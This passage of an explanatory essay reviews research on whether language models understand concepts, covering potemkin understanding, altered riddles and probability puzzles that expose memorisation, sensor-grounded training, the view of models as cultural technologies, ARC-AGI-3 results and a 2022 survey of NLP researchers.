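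A person who answers the keystone question correctly is right about the whole concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", a term taken from the fake Potemkin villages, if it answers that question correctly but is wrong about the concept elsewhere. Suppose that people interpret "haiku" only as 5-7-5 or as 5-8-5. Asking how many syllables the middle line has would then be enough to test a person, but a model might correctly answer seven and still accept a poem with lines of 4, 9 and 4 syllables.

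Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example of its own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples, where guessing would misjudge 50 per cent. The researchers report this failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1. The models also failed 40 per cent of the time at both writing and editing.

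In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that the first and third lines of an ABAB verse rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, answered correctly that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step.

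A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human comparison and that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. Both criticisms are fair. If people also fail some of these tasks after giving a correct definition, then a correct definition does not show that people understand the concept either. However, the post wrongly halves all three failure rates, since the researchers doubled only the one for judging examples. The study still gives good evidence that these models' correct definitions were a poor guide to whether they could use the concepts. We might expect this of a learner trained on text, because books repeat the definition of a sonnet in similar words but do not contain a newly written sonnet.

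These models date from 2025 or earlier, but tests of newer ones have found related gaps. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the rules of invented physical worlds and then apply them. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly in all five trials, but in two it dropped or distorted a rule when rewriting them for use. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was bloated or badly organised. Its score of two out of five therefore understates how well it understood the physics.

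*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) had models judge definitions instead of writing them, as they are usually asked to do. GPT-5.2 rejected about 96 per cent of the false definitions but also most of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and 37 per cent of the false ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds was about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model that rejected everything.

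*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorted the mistakes that models made on problems in quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles. Weaker models mostly made conceptual errors. The stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, rarely made such errors, but they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for.

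### Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this. They gave every item ten times to each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave 100 people six items each.

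| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Models usually got altered riddles wrong because they answered as if there were a trick. To test whether memorisation was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to get the altered version wrong. This is strong evidence that memorised text raised scores on the real riddles and lowered them on the altered ones.

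The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. Few participants knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded answers from those who did. So the experiment does not show how often people who know the cowboy riddle by heart would get the altered one wrong. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that an altered riddle had no trick.

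Probability puzzles show the same effect, with and without such reasoning. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight pairs of models. One model in each pair used a chain of thought, meaning that it wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises but 0.59 on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes but kept the mathematics the same, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average.

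One of their problems alters the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The host doesn't know this and opens, at random, one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

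| Behind the contestant's door | Probability | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The first row's product is 1/3, and all the products add up to 1/2. The contestant's own door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, so it is better not to switch. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the famous version.

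Most models did considerably better on the misleading problems when they wrote out steps, and ChatGPT 5.4 in its "Thinking" mode scored highest, at 0.84. This suggests that the models in the riddle experiment might also have done better with time to reason. But the written steps are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that some models performed better after training on invalid steps.

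A model that gives the wrong answer about the cowboy may still have learned what "Monday" means. It may have the right information but follow a familiar pattern instead, as a hurried reader might. The results matter more for whether a model conveys facts to its users than for whether it has learned meanings. If a model would have answered differently when the same problem was worded another way, its correct answer is partly luck. Users can also mislead models. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt, with a plausible justification written by another model, scores fell by 34 per cent on average.

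### Systems that learn from more than text

Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn only from form. Developers now also train models on images, human preferences, the results of using tools, and rewards for completing tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for any large transformer that processes language, code, images or commands to tools. When a model with additional training succeeds, its success may depend on that training, so it can't refute Bender and Koller or confirm Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text is enough. Models trained only on text provide a fairer test, but they are not the systems most people use.

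Suppose a chatbot can read a thermometer in a kettle by sending a command, and it receives the reply "96". The reply is only a string, but unlike any sentence in the training text, it depends on the temperature of the water at that moment. If the chatbot gained access to the thermometer only after training, it can report the temperature, but its weights contain nothing learned from the thermometer. If it had access during training and developers rewarded it for stopping the kettle at the right temperature, the reward would also depend on the water, and training could select internal states for tracking the temperature.

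The octopus argument depends on the premise that the training data consist only of expressions, which is no longer true for a system like this. The system also has something like the connections to perception and action that Block included in a concept's role. Harnad's problem becomes easier for words such as "hot", though one thermometer reading grounds the word much less than a lifetime of touching hot things does.

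Adding a sensor to a model does not affect other sceptical arguments. Searle would treat the thermometer's reading as one more symbol for the man in the Chinese room to look up. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires, and they could say the same of a model with a thermometer. A sensor also does not show that a system is aware of heat or of the colour red. But people who accept these arguments can no longer support them by pointing out that models learn only from text, since some newer systems have cameras.

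### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries also led her, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy to predict that models should be better at passing on what people have discovered than at discovering new things. Henry Farrell, who co-wrote a 2025 *Science* article on the same theme with Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*.

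Discovery involves what Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik call an inverse problem, in which a learner has to work out what structure in a new and changing world produced the data it receives. Children do this by trying things and seeing what happens, and they discover new causal relationships better than language models do. They can then tell other people, who add the result to the culture. A model learns from the written record of such experiments but does not learn from its own contact with the physical world. It can summarise, organise and recombine the record, and may distort it.

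Farrell and Shalizi also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which simplify things too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole and lose information in the process. On this view, models could be very useful and change society a great deal while still depending on people to investigate the world.

The prediction is plausible for a model that only answers questions using what it learned in training, but less secure for systems that can act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning while a model is in use. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this ability in unfamiliar environments, which a system has to learn by acting in them. People can solve all the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50 per cent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored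 62.7 per cent in September.

The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program around a model that controls how the model is called and what information it receives. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so the score reflects the whole system and not just the model. But with either harness, the rise is strong evidence against any fixed limit on learning from new experience. A library cannot learn how an unfamiliar environment works, so a system that can is more than a library, even if it learned most of what it knows from books.

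Small artificial environments are still much simpler than nature. Models scored lower on *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of scientific thinking, though the models tested were earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the problems on a single attempt and half of them with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.4. By this measure, these models were poor at discovery, but the large gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

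Avena and colleagues note that models have also contributed to research in mathematics. This is discovery too, but it is a weak test of the cultural-technology view, because a mathematician can find and check a proof without making any new observations. Gopnik's argument applies best to questions whose answers are not implied by anything people have recorded, such as how a new material behaves when heated. A model cannot learn such an answer from text alone. It could propose an experiment, and with suitable equipment it might carry it out, but then it would be learning from the material as well as from the culture.

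### A survey of language researchers

Researchers who build and study these systems were divided in 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". For a model that also had access to images or similar data, 67 per cent agreed.

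The survey ran in May and June, before the release of ChatGPT. It drew 480 responses, and the results cover the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. Respondents could agree or disagree, weakly or fully, but could not choose a neutral answer. The survey did not define "understand", and respondents were instructed to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word rather than the models. The statement was also about what some model could do, so respondents could agree with it and still think that no existing model understood anything.

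Agreement varied between groups. It was 58 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women, and 61 per cent in the United States but 31 per cent in Europe. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but only about 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association. The overall figure implies that about 37 per cent of the respondents outside the United States agreed. If we weight the two groups by the association's membership, we get

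0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37 ≈ 45 per cent

The even split is therefore partly a result of who answered, though the field would still be divided after this correction.

Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers apparently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that nobody could establish this just by reading its answers.
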